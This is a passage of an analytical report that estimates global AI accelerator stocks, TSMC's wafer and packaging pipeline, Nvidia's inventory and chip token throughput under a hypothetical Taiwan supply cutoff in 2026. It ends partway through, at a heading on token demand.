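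Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock. Sales totals already include chips that vendors sold to a middleman, so smuggling those chips changes who can use the stock but not its size.

The sales totals also include chips that have since failed or been retired, because Epoch AI does not subtract them. Over one year this probably makes little difference. Sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is young. The chips in the database from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the stock at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the extrapolated stock a year later. Chips typically last probably three to six years, so retirements in the first year after a cutoff would mainly involve these older chips, and owners would have good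 reason to postpone them. New chips can fail too. At 5% a year, the rate assumed in the earlier service example, an operating stock of 39 million H100e would lose about 2 million in a year, or less than three weeks of sales at the late-2026 pace. At 10%, also an assumption, it would lose about 4 million. New deliveries normally make up for these losses, but after a cutoff all replacements would have to come from the buffer.

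### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100e total leaves out memory. The H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it can hold a larger model, but each chip counts as one H100e. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. It is less reliable for inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the same year.

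The difference especially affects the uninstalled stock, because those machines are nearly all recent models, while the operating stock still includes many Hoppers. If newer chips do more inference per H100e, installing those machines would raise inference capacity by more than the 25% calculated above. For training, the increase is probably closer to 25%.

Networking limits how many accelerators can work on one job, and a world total doesn't show that limit. In the total, 72 Blackwell GPUs wired together in one rack count the same as 72 in unconnected servers, and sites that no single developer could combine are added together. In June 2025 the largest data centre, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, had about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. The delivered stock was then about 12 million H100e. To keep expanding its largest training run after a cutoff, a developer would need accelerators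 close enough together, or with fast enough links between sites, to work as one machine. It could run out of those long before the world's supply of chips was exhausted.

Programs tuned for Nvidia's GPUs need work before they run well on TPUs or Trainium, and some chips have less stable software than others. A developer whose Nvidia deliveries stopped might find TPUs to rent, but it would have to adapt its code before they were of much use. In the first months, a spare H100e of one make may therefore not replace a missing H100e of another.

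## Production data on chips still in the factories

Sales records start only when a vendor books a sale, about half a year after an accelerator enters production. No company publishes how many accelerators are at each stage of production. Outsiders can estimate the number with Little's law, by multiplying the output rate by the cycle time, but they have to estimate both of those too.

### How long each stage takes

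TSMC does not publish current cycle times for its leading processes. Its 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm process behind Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, is usually said to take about three months from blank wafer to finished wafer. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, a newsletter article from October 2021, gives that figure and predicts a much longer time for 3 nm. A 3 nm wafer would need 30 to 35 exposures on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns but work slowly. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said at the time that 3 nm production would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in no revenue until early 2023, because the wafers took so long to get through the fab. TSMC has since had years to speed up the process, and four months is a reasonable guess for 3 nm in 2026.

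There is even less evidence on cycle time for 2 nm, which entered volume production in late 2025. TSMC's days of inventory rose from 80 to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of 2 nm, and fell to 82 in the third as more wafers shipped. This is consistent with a cycle time of several months but isn't enough to determine the exact length. An error in the 2 nm cycle time would have little effect on an estimate for late 2026, since most accelerators then in production still used the older processes.

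Epoch AI assumes 10 weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of 8 to 14. It allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it into dies, then about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten, for CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final testing. These are modelling assumptions drawn from industry sources, and they vary across Epoch AI's work. Its *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for logic, and an Epoch AI analysis of supply constraints uses 16, perhaps because the count starts at some point during fabrication.

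The assumed range for HBM is 8 to 16 weeks from its arrival at the designer or the packaging line to the accelerator's sale. This excludes the months that memory makers need beforehand to fabricate and stack the memory dies.

Together, these figures mean that a wafer started on the day of a cutoff would have become a saleable accelerator about six months later.

### How many wafers TSMC makes

The most widely quoted output figure for 2026 is 175,000 3 nm wafers a month. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, took it from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which gave a capacity range of 160,000 to 175,000 in June. Sohail's headline incorrectly calls this production. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cited another newspaper's report that TSMC could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter.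 For 2 nm, TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* gives 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in the first half of the year and a planned 100,000 by the end of the year.

TSMC's revenue offers a rough check on the 3 nm figure. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion, with 3 nm accounting for 30% of wafer revenue. Wafers made up about 85% of total revenue in late 2025. If that share held, 3 nm wafers would have brought in about $10.3 billion. At Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have shipped about 171,000 of them a month.

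The same calculation works less well a quarter later. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language record of TSMC's October call, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion and a 3 nm share of 33%. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be 218,000 wafers a month, more than TSMC reportedly had the capacity to make. Higher prices probably explain most of the difference. Sohail expected a 15% increase, and an average price of $25,000 would bring the result back to 175,000. The reported capacity is therefore believable, but revenue can confirm it only to within about 25%.

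The same method gives roughly another 200,000 wafers a month for the 5 nm family. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, so the split between the two is changing.

Only some of these roughly 375,000 wafers a month carry accelerator dies. That share is easiest to estimate from packaging capacity, because accelerators use nearly all of it. TSMC mounts the dies and the memory on CoWoS wafers, which are discs of interposers. According to Epoch AI, the four main designers used around 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, or 12% of a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million. They also used about 540,000 CoWoS wafers, or 90% of capacity. That is about 1.35 CoWoS wafers for each logic wafer.

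Epoch AI expects CoWoS capacity to be between 90,000 and 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. If accelerators take 90% of the midpoint and the ratio of logic wafers to CoWoS wafers stays the same as in 2025, they will need about 65,000 logic wafers a month, or 17% of TSMC's output at 5 nm and 3 nm. TSMC does not disclose CoWoS capacity, and the real figure may be higher. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk of a monthly rate in 2027 at least twice Epoch AI's midpoint for the end of 2026.

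### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The example below treats every accelerator as having two logic dies of 800 square millimetres each, roughly like a Blackwell GPU. Each die is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

A wafer is 300 millimetres across. Dividing its area by the area of a die gives 88, but dies are rectangular and many at the edge would be incomplete. For a wafer of radius r and a die of area A, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

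πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

which gives 64 here. Some of these will have defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies with none is e^(−AD). TSMC does not publish yields for its customers' chips, so the example assumes 70%, which corresponds to about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. Designers can often sell a flawed die with the bad part switched off, which would raise the usable share.

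| Step | Assumption | Result per month |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers for accelerators | 17% of 375,000 | 65,000 wafers |
| Whole dies | 64 per wafer | 4.2 million dies |
| Good dies | 70% yield | 2.9 million dies |
| Accelerators entering packaging | 2 dies each | 1.46 million |
| Accelerators that pass | 95% packaging yield | 1.38 million |
| Computing power | 2.5 H100e each | 3.5 million H100e |

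The last step uses the rating of a Blackwell GPU, which is about the same as the average rating of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in mid-2026. Nvidia's Rubin has a higher rating, so any wafers that already carry Rubin dies make the result too low.

At 3.5 million H100e a month, the factories would produce a little over 10 million a quarter, and extrapolated sales for the fourth quarter of 2026 were also about 10 million. The assumptions are too uncertain to expect such a close match, since a yield of 60% or 80% would have been just as easy to defend. The match does suggest that wafer counts and sales records give about the same estimate of the industry's size.

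The amount in the pipeline is this monthly rate multiplied by the time spent at each stage. Chips spend 3.5 months in the fab, halfway between the cycle times for the 5 nm family and 3 nm.

| Stage | Time | In process, million H100e | Needed to finish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in fabs | 3.5 months | 12 | The rest of the fab process, packaging, HBM |
| Dies in testing, cutting or waiting | 2 weeks | 1.6 | Packaging, HBM |
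| Accelerators in packaging, assembly and final test | 8 weeks | 6.4 | The rest of the packaging line, then testers |

The pipeline holds about 20 million H100e, or around 40% of everything the industry would have delivered by the end of 2026. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cycle times. If output is 3.3 million H100e a month, the rate implied by sales, the pipeline holds 16 million with the shortest plausible times (three months in the fab and eight weeks after it) and 26 million with the longest (four and a half months and 14 weeks). Allowing for growth in wafer starts would raise the central estimate by up to a quarter.

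The pipeline holds enough unfinished chips to cover nearly six months of planned deliveries, but the factories would finish almost none of them in the reference cutoff.

### What each stage would need

A half-made wafer is useless without a fab that can complete it. It has been through some of the hundreds of steps in a process tuned to particular machines, and a rival's fab uses different steps and different masks (the templates that carry the circuit pattern). Wei told analysts in July that changing chipmakers is not easy, and that it takes about five years to go from choosing a technology to full production. Even TSMC's 4 nm fab in Arizona could not simply take in thousands of part-processed wafers from Taiwan, because it would need matching machines with spare capacity. The 12 million H100e in the fabs, the largest part of the pipeline, should therefore count as zero.

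Accelerators already in packaging are little better off. Once TSMC has fixed a die to its interposer, another company would have to continue a process it doesn't run, on a part it didn't design for. Only accelerators that have left the CoWoS line and await final assembly or testing have a good chance of being finished. If those steps take the last one or two of the eight weeks, this group amounts to 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e. With the ports open, these accelerators could go to test plants abroad and add one or two weeks of planned deliveries. Testing them might take much longer than one or two weeks, since Wei also said that testers were in short supply.

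That leaves the finished dies. They are the only unfinished stock that somebody else could in principle turn into accelerators, given packaging and memory.

### Die banks

Designers keep die banks, or stores of unpackaged dies, partly to save time. Dies take months to make and far less time to package, so a firm with dies in store can fill an unexpected order in about ten weeks instead of six months. It can also wait to decide which memory to attach and avoid tying up money in HBM too early. Some firms also keep die banks in case they lose their supplier, as Huawei did before it lost access to TSMC.

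Bare dies generally keep for years in sealed packs of dry nitrogen, which protect them from moisture and from corrosion of their metal contacts. A stored accelerator die would probably become outdated well before it became unusable.

In August 2026 a store of this kind built up by accident. TechRadar's *TSMC reportedly has $1 billion of Apple chips awaiting delivery of DRAM* cites Tim Culpan, a semiconductor analyst in Taipei, who reported that about $1 billion of finished Apple wafers were sitting at TSMC because the memory for them had not arrived. The wafers carried the A20 Pro, a 2 nm phone processor. In Apple's earlier processors, the memory went on top of the finished die at a later step, so a memory shortage held up only the final assembly. For the A20 Pro, Apple chose a packaging method related to CoWoS, in which TSMC joins processor and memory side by side at the wafer level, so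 TSMC can't start packaging until it has both.

Apple could no longer do any of the packaging while it waited for memory, but by TechRadar's account the wafers were piling up in good condition. TechRadar's conclusion that Apple can no longer stockpile dies while it waits therefore seems too strong. At an assumed $30,000 a wafer, the pile was about 33,000 wafers, or two to three weeks of TSMC's 2 nm capacity earlier in the year. Any count of wafers made would have included them, but Apple could not make any phones from them until the memory came.

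Accelerators depend on memory in the same way. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many accelerator dies are in storage. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished inventory has already entered packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%, which leaves about 30% as bare dies. The example above implies 20% bare dies, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis assumed an even split. The difference would matter after a cutoff because bare dies can be sent to another packaging plant, but most partly packaged ones can't.

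Large deliberate die banks seem unlikely in 2026. Wei said that TSMC checks the buildings and racks of AI data centres to make sure customers are not stockpiling its chips. Wafers are also scarce. In 2025, when packaging was the main bottleneck, dies could pile up waiting for it, but in September 2026 *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described shortages of both wafers and packaging.

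### Memory for the stored dies

HBM is scarce now but would probably become abundant after a cutoff. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that memory makers can't quickly convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, mainly because they lack the tools that make vertical connections through each die. But if packaging stopped in Taiwan, the South Korean plants would keep making HBM and have hardly any buyers for it.

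This holds for HBM3E, the generation that Blackwell GPUs use. With the next generation, HBM4, Korean memory production depends partly on Taiwan. Each stack sits on a base die that handles its communication with the processor, and TSMC makes that die for SK Hynix's HBM4, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*. In a cutoff, SK Hynix could complete HBM4 only until it ran out of base dies. Samsung is less exposed because it has its own foundry.

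Digital Today reported that SK Hynix expected HBM3E to remain its main product in 2026, with a gradual move to HBM4. A cutoff late in the year would thus leave older designs with plenty of memory. Rubin would be worse off because it needs HBM4, and surplus HBM3E would not help because a package designed for one generation can't take the other.

### Where the unfinished stock is

Nearly all of this production is in Taiwan, spread over several cities. TSMC makes 2 nm wafers in Hsinchu, in the north, and Kaohsiung, in the south. Its 3 nm production is centred on Tainan, also in the south. Global Semi Research describes a project to convert part of Fab 15B, in central Taiwan, to 3 nm, which would add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. An earthquake would be unlikely to ruin wafers equally at all these sites, so the complete stop assumed in the reference cutoff fits a war or blockade better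 than a natural disaster.

The Arizona fab makes wafers outside Taiwan, but it has had to send its Blackwell dies to Taiwan for packaging, so it does not yet provide a separate supply of finished accelerators. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, from December 4, 2026, still lists two advanced-packaging plants in Arizona as planned. After a cutoff, the fab could keep running until it ran out of chemicals or spare parts. Its unpackaged dies would accumulate in the United States as a die bank, which would be very valuable once someone could package them.

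Few companies could do that work. Intel packages chips in New Mexico with its own technology, EMIB. In mid-2026, TSMC's customers were becoming interested in a newer version called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed this, saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that any outside help would let them buy more of TSMC's wafers. Samsung and the American firm Amkor have advanced-packaging lines in South Korea.

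TSMC does about 90% of CoWoS-type packaging, so on the example's figures, all other companies together could package at most around 0.4 million H100e a month. This limit is generous because some of their capacity is also in Taiwan, where ASE, the largest independent packaging company, has its main plants, and the lines elsewhere already have customers. Even at the full rate, the example's 1.6 million H100e of loose dies would take four months to package, and the designers would first have to adapt their products. Package size is another obstacle. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and in October Wei said he thought no other company could do so.

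No one could add packaging lines quickly either. Chen reported in July that the equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, even with no disruption to suppliers.

After packaging, accelerators still need cheaper parts, some of which were already scarce. EconoTimes reports that Broadcom was short of printed circuit boards and optical components, and that such shortages can hold back finished products even when there is enough silicon. Wei said power-management chips were also scarce. Factories make these chips with decades-old processes, but every AI server needs many of them.

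Shipping could be disrupted too, even if Taiwan's airports stayed open. Wafers travel mostly by air, and Cathay Pacific's cargo arm carries 30% of the world's wafer traffic, according to a German industry representative cited in the Daily Herald's *Iran war choke-points begin to cast doubt on global chip supply*. In March 2026 the war with Iran kept the airline from fully serving its hub in Dubai.

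### Gas and helium in 2026

The same war tested how long Taiwan's factories could run without imported fuel. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most commercial ships, and Qatar, a major exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), declared that it could not meet its contracts. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and Goldman Sachs estimated that 37% of Taiwan's LNG came from the Middle East.

Taiwan held about 11 days of LNG, the legal minimum. Japan had about three weeks, and South Korea had room to store at least 52 days. Morgan Stanley estimated that ships already on their way to Taiwan carried another few weeks' supply, and by mid-March Taiwan's government had secured cargoes for all of March and April and over half of May. The headline claim in Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*, that the blockade was days away from crippling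 Taiwan's chip industry, was an exaggeration.

Helium was a separate worry. Chip plants use it to cool wafers and prevent contamination, and Qatar processes about a third of the world's supply. Taiwan's economics ministry said chipmakers could buy from the United States and Australia instead. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg Economics analyst, thought a long shortage might lead chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable ones. In that case, AI chips would be among the last products affected.

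Production continued during the crisis. In April TSMC expected higher prices for some gases and chemicals, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call, and its revenue then rose 12% in the second quarter. But Taiwan kept production going by buying from other sellers, whose ships could still reach it, so the crisis is weak evidence of what would happen in a blockade of the island itself.

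In a blockade, no new gas would arrive to supplement the reserve. If the reserve kept every plant running for 11 days, TSMC would complete the accelerators within 11 days of the end of the line, about 1.3 million H100e, while wafers at the start of the process would get only about a tenth of the way through the fab. The government could stretch the gas by cutting power to other users, and an energy official promised in March to keep the chip plants' supply stable, but clearing the whole pipeline would take about six months. From 2027 the legal minimum reserve rises to 14 days, which would allow TSMC to complete about 0.3 million more H100e. The finished accelerators would also have to get out of Taiwan, and a blockade tight enough to keep out gas tankers would leave only air freight, if flights continued.

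## Company accounts of unsold chips and parts

Counting wafers gives only an indirect estimate of how many accelerators are still unsold. Company accounts offer a more direct one, because listed chipmakers report every quarter what their unsold goods cost them. The figure is a sum of money that covers many products, so turning it into months takes some care. Nvidia's is the easiest to use, since data-centre products brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. (Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so it calls this the second quarter of fiscal 2027.)

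### From dollars to months

The simplest conversion compares inventory with cost of revenue, which is roughly what a company spent on the goods it sold during the quarter:

months of inventory = 3 × inventory / quarterly cost of revenue

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports inventory of $31.6 billion and cost of revenue of $24.1 billion for the quarter, so inventory equals 3.9 months of cost of revenue. This uses closing inventory instead of the average because a cutoff would leave Nvidia with whatever it held that day.

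Inventory is recorded at cost, so dividing it by revenue would understate how long it could cover sales. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, was 75%, so goods that cost $1 sell for about $4. Dividing Nvidia's inventory by its revenue would give only one month.

For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so its cost of revenue was about $29.2 billion. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) puts inventory at $39.7 billion, or 4.1 months of cost of revenue at that quarter's rate. Insider uses AI to summarize company filings, so this figure is a little less reliable than the July one.

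The table adds earlier quarters, using Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for October 2025 and the results Nvidia (2026) published in February. The July 2025 inventory is the January 2025 balance plus the increase over the following six months.

| Quarter ending | Inventory, $ billion | Cost of revenue, $ billion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 3.5 |
| October 2025 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
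| January 2026 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| April 2026 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 3.8 |
| July 2026 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| October 2026 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 |

Nvidia's inventory grew more than 2.6-fold in 15 months, but it always covered between 3.5 and 4.1 months of sales. Under Little's law, ordinary working stock would be about this large, because a company that sells twice as much needs about twice as many goods in production. If Nvidia had been building a reserve against a cutoff, its inventory should have covered more months of sales over time.

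### The part that is ready to ship

In its quarterly report filed in August, Nvidia (2026) divides inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. This table uses the same conversion to months as before.

| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion (0.7 months) | $11.3 billion (1.4 months) |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion (1.6 months) | $13.4 billion (1.7 months) |
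| Finished goods | $8.8 billion (1.5 months) | $6.9 billion (0.9 months) |
| Total | $21.4 billion (3.8 months) | $31.6 billion (3.9 months) |

In the reference cutoff, only the finished goods would be immediately usable. The raw materials, probably mostly HBM, and nearly all the work in process would be useless without Taiwan's packaging lines. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its work in process needs only a final test or mounting on a board. Plants elsewhere could do those steps if the ports stayed open.

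Nvidia's finished goods at the end of July 2026 would have lasted about 26 days, less than half as long as a year earlier. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, calculated that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of inventory in July 2026, up from 42% in July 2025. Finished goods were therefore worth about $8.7 billion in July 2025, or two months of sales at cost. Total inventory rose from 3.5 to 3.9 months over the year, so the total alone would make Nvidia look slightly better protected.

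If finished goods were still 22% of inventory in October, they were worth $8.6 billion and would have covered 0.9 months. The share could easily have changed, because Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems started shipping in volume that quarter and some of July's parts would have become finished machines. Finished goods would have covered 1.7 months at January's share of 41%, or 0.7 months if their value had stayed at $6.9 billion.

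Accounting for growth lowers these estimates slightly. Nvidia's cost of revenue rose about 1.9-fold in the year to October. If planned sales kept growing at that pace, the finished goods would last about 0.8 months instead of 0.9. The full inventory would last about 3.4 months instead of 4.1, even if Nvidia could complete and sell all of it.

Extrapolated world sales in late 2026 were about 10 million H100e a quarter. Nvidia probably accounts for around 60% of them, or 2 million H100e a month, so its 0.9 months of finished goods would hold roughly 1.8 million H100e. That would keep deliveries from all designers on plan for about 16 days. This estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia's finished goods also include networking equipment, ordinary processors and graphics cards for PCs. PC sales were slow in the July quarter, so graphics cards may take up more of the stock than their share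 of revenue would suggest.

Nvidia reports only a worldwide total for each class of inventory. The location of finished goods would matter mainly if the ports closed, because Nvidia would then lose whatever was still in Taiwan. If half of the finished goods were there, the 16 days would fall to eight.

The surviving goods would also not be available to every buyer. Nvidia announced in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028. By July, customers had also paid $2.8 billion for goods they had not yet received. A developer without an existing order might get none of the finished stock, no matter how many days it would last the industry as a whole.

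### Stock for a new product

Nvidia's inventory rose by $5.8 billion between April and July, which the company said was in preparation for Vera Rubin. Companies build up this kind of stock to sell it within months. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin systems in August, and they brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter.

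How much this inventory would help therefore depends on when a cutoff happens. A cutoff in late July would have left Nvidia with a dwindling supply of finished Blackwells and a large stock of parts for Rubin, which nobody could yet buy. Nvidia could not have used Rubin's HBM4 in Blackwells in the meantime. Three months later, more of the Rubin parts would have been in machines that customers could use.

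Inventory kept rising after the launch, probably because Nvidia was preparing to sell far more Rubins in the next quarter than in the first. It had little reason to hold finished accelerators in reserve, because in August it expected supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028.

An inventory total can also include both old and new generations of chips. Nvidia was still shipping Hopper GPUs to China under American export licences in the July quarter, though these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Any Hoppers in stock at the time of a cutoff would count as finished goods, but each would add less computing power than a Blackwell or Rubin.

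### Why a dollar of stock is a poor unit

Rising memory prices have made the estimate of months of supply less reliable. Nvidia had recently bought much of the memory it held in July, at high prices, while its cost of revenue for the quarter reflected parts bought earlier for less. Dividing the value of the stock by that cost overstates how long the stock would last. If the $11.3 billion of raw materials were all memory, and its price had risen by half since Nvidia bought the memory in the products it was selling, the same stock would have cost $7.6 billion at the old price and would cover 0.9 months of production instead of 1.4.

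The distortion will later reverse. In August, Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, mainly because of memory costs. Once cost of revenue includes the expensive parts, older and cheaper inventory will seem to cover fewer months, even if the number of chips held has not changed.

Nvidia's accounts value an unfinished accelerator at what the company has spent on it so far, which is less than its final cost, so the dollar value of work in process understates the number of chips in it. In July, work in process equaled about seven weeks of sales at cost, while Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between finished wafer and sale. The two figures are consistent if Nvidia had already spent about 70% of the final cost of the average unfinished accelerator, which is plausible because the memory is so expensive. The comparison is loose, but it suggests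 that the accounts and the production estimates describe the same pipeline.

Accounts can also leave out working chips, because companies write down inventory when they no longer expect to recover its cost. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip it had designed for China, after the US government began to require an export licence for it. The charge covered chips in stock and orders Nvidia had already placed. The chips still worked, and after a cutoff, buyers might want hardware that Nvidia had given up on selling. The amount seems small in 2026, though. Nvidia recorded inventory provisions of $1.6 billion in the six months to July, or about six days of sales at cost, and some of that was probably for goods that nobody could use.

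### Promises to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments are far larger than its inventory. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and, according to both Insider and Shilov, $390 billion in October. The October commitments would cover 40 months at that quarter's cost of revenue, but the goods do not exist yet.

Almost none of Nvidia's supply commitments represent chips or parts that already exist, because a supply commitment is an agreement to pay for future output or for the capacity to make it. Nvidia expected about $92 billion of the July total to fall due by the end of January 2027, another $87 billion in the following financial year and $88 billion in the year after that. Most of the money was for memory and manufacturing facilities. Since memory prices were rising, some of the increase in commitments may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

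Under an agreement from November, the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand the package substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Package substrates are the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. Nvidia expects production at the plant, in Taoyuan in northern Taiwan, to begin in the second half of 2027 and the full additional capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028. If a cutoff came in late 2026, the agreement would not yet have provided any substrates.

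A cutoff could also release both sides from many of these promises, and a closed factory could not deliver accelerators even under a binding contract. Supply contracts commonly excuse a supplier stopped by war or natural disaster, and Qatar claimed this protection when it could not deliver its gas in 2026. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its agreements before it places firm orders, although changes may cost it money.

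The memory contracts might survive a cutoff, because most HBM comes from South Korea. Nvidia might keep buying stacks it could not attach to anything, either to secure its place in the queue for when packaging resumed or to use them at a packaging plant outside Taiwan. It is already working with Amkor to expand packaging capacity there. The contracts could affect who recovers first, but they do not add to the months that existing accelerators can cover.

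Shilov also mentions $540 billion of combined commitments to suppliers and customers. Similar totals in Nvidia's July accounts included cloud rentals, data-centre leases and investments in other companies, none of which are unsold chips.

### TSMC, Broadcom, AMD and SK Hynix

TSMC reported 82 days of inventory, or 2.7 months, for the third quarter of 2026. This is shorter than the three to four months that a leading wafer spends in the fab, partly because an unfinished wafer has not yet incurred its full cost. If a wafer takes 3.5 months and its costs build up evenly, the average unfinished wafer has incurred half of them. The unfinished wafers would then be worth 1.75 months of sales at cost, or about 53 days. Raw materials, spare parts and finished wafers awaiting shipment could make up the other 29 days.

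The 82-day figure covers everything TSMC makes, including phone and PC chips, and almost none of that stock would become accelerators after a cutoff. It is useful mainly as a check on cycle times.

Unsold TPUs would appear in Broadcom's accounts, not Google's. If the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 each cost as much to make as a TPU v7, about $5,000, a quarter's shipments would appear in inventory at about $4 billion. Every $1 billion of finished TPUs would then be 200,000 chips, which is about half a million H100e or three weeks of shipments. Broadcom combines TPUs with networking and other chips in its inventory, so it is hard to tell how much of the total is finished TPUs. Its large software business also adds to the cost of revenue without needing inventory, so dividing total inventory by total cost of revenue would understate how long its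 chips would last.

AMD's mix of products could easily mislead in the opposite direction. AI chips brought in only about a fifth of its revenue in 2024, and the rest came mainly from processors for servers, PCs and games consoles. For example, a hypothetical company with $8 billion of inventory and a quarterly cost of revenue of $4 billion has six months of stock. If AI chips account for a fifth of its costs but only a tenth of its inventory, its AI chips would last three months. A surplus of PC processors would raise the company's total inventory without adding any AI chips.

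SK Hynix's inventory figure doesn't show how much HBM it holds, because it also includes ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers. Nvidia's raw materials inventory is probably a better guide to how much HBM is waiting to go into accelerators. Its value tripled in the first half of Nvidia's financial year, but some of the increase may be memory that was previously counted in a supplier's inventory.

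When SK Hynix sells a memory stack to Nvidia, the value of the industry's combined inventory can grow even though no memory has been added. SK Hynix records the stack at what it cost to make, while Nvidia records it at what it paid. If a stack costs $400 to make and sells for $1,000 (both invented figures), the sale adds $600 to the two companies' combined inventory. The same thing happens when TSMC sells a wafer to a chip designer. Adding up inventories along the supply chain therefore gives a total that can't be converted into months of supply using a single cost of revenue. Each company's goods have to be converted into accelerators first.

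## Usage data on the demand to be covered

Months of service and months of training growth both depend on how much people use AI. Nobody publishes that demand in H100e. Companies report revenue or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and researchers have to convert these figures into H100e.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce. It counts the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with a trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

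A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores the intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights and the cache from memory for every token. Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is slower.

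Prefill does much more arithmetic than decoding for each byte moved, so arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave memory, limits decoding. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200s can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 readings, or 868 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred.

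Serving many users at once spreads that cost. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds, and the data movement takes about 869 + 0.5B. Operators can overlap the two by starting prefill for the next group while the current one is decoding, so each group takes

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

With 100 users, the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens a second. With 869 users, it produces about 667,000, and adding more users does not increase the total.

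Longer prompts reduce output sharply because part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as typical of a coding agent's request. It also models 128,000-token prompts, since long coding sessions can exceed that length.

Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI calibrated its estimate against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of tests by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The calibration lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

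The correction is uncertain for large systems. Before calibration, the model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less in the tests with the highest output. The largest Kimi tests also used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the headline figures are extrapolations.

### How many tokens people might want

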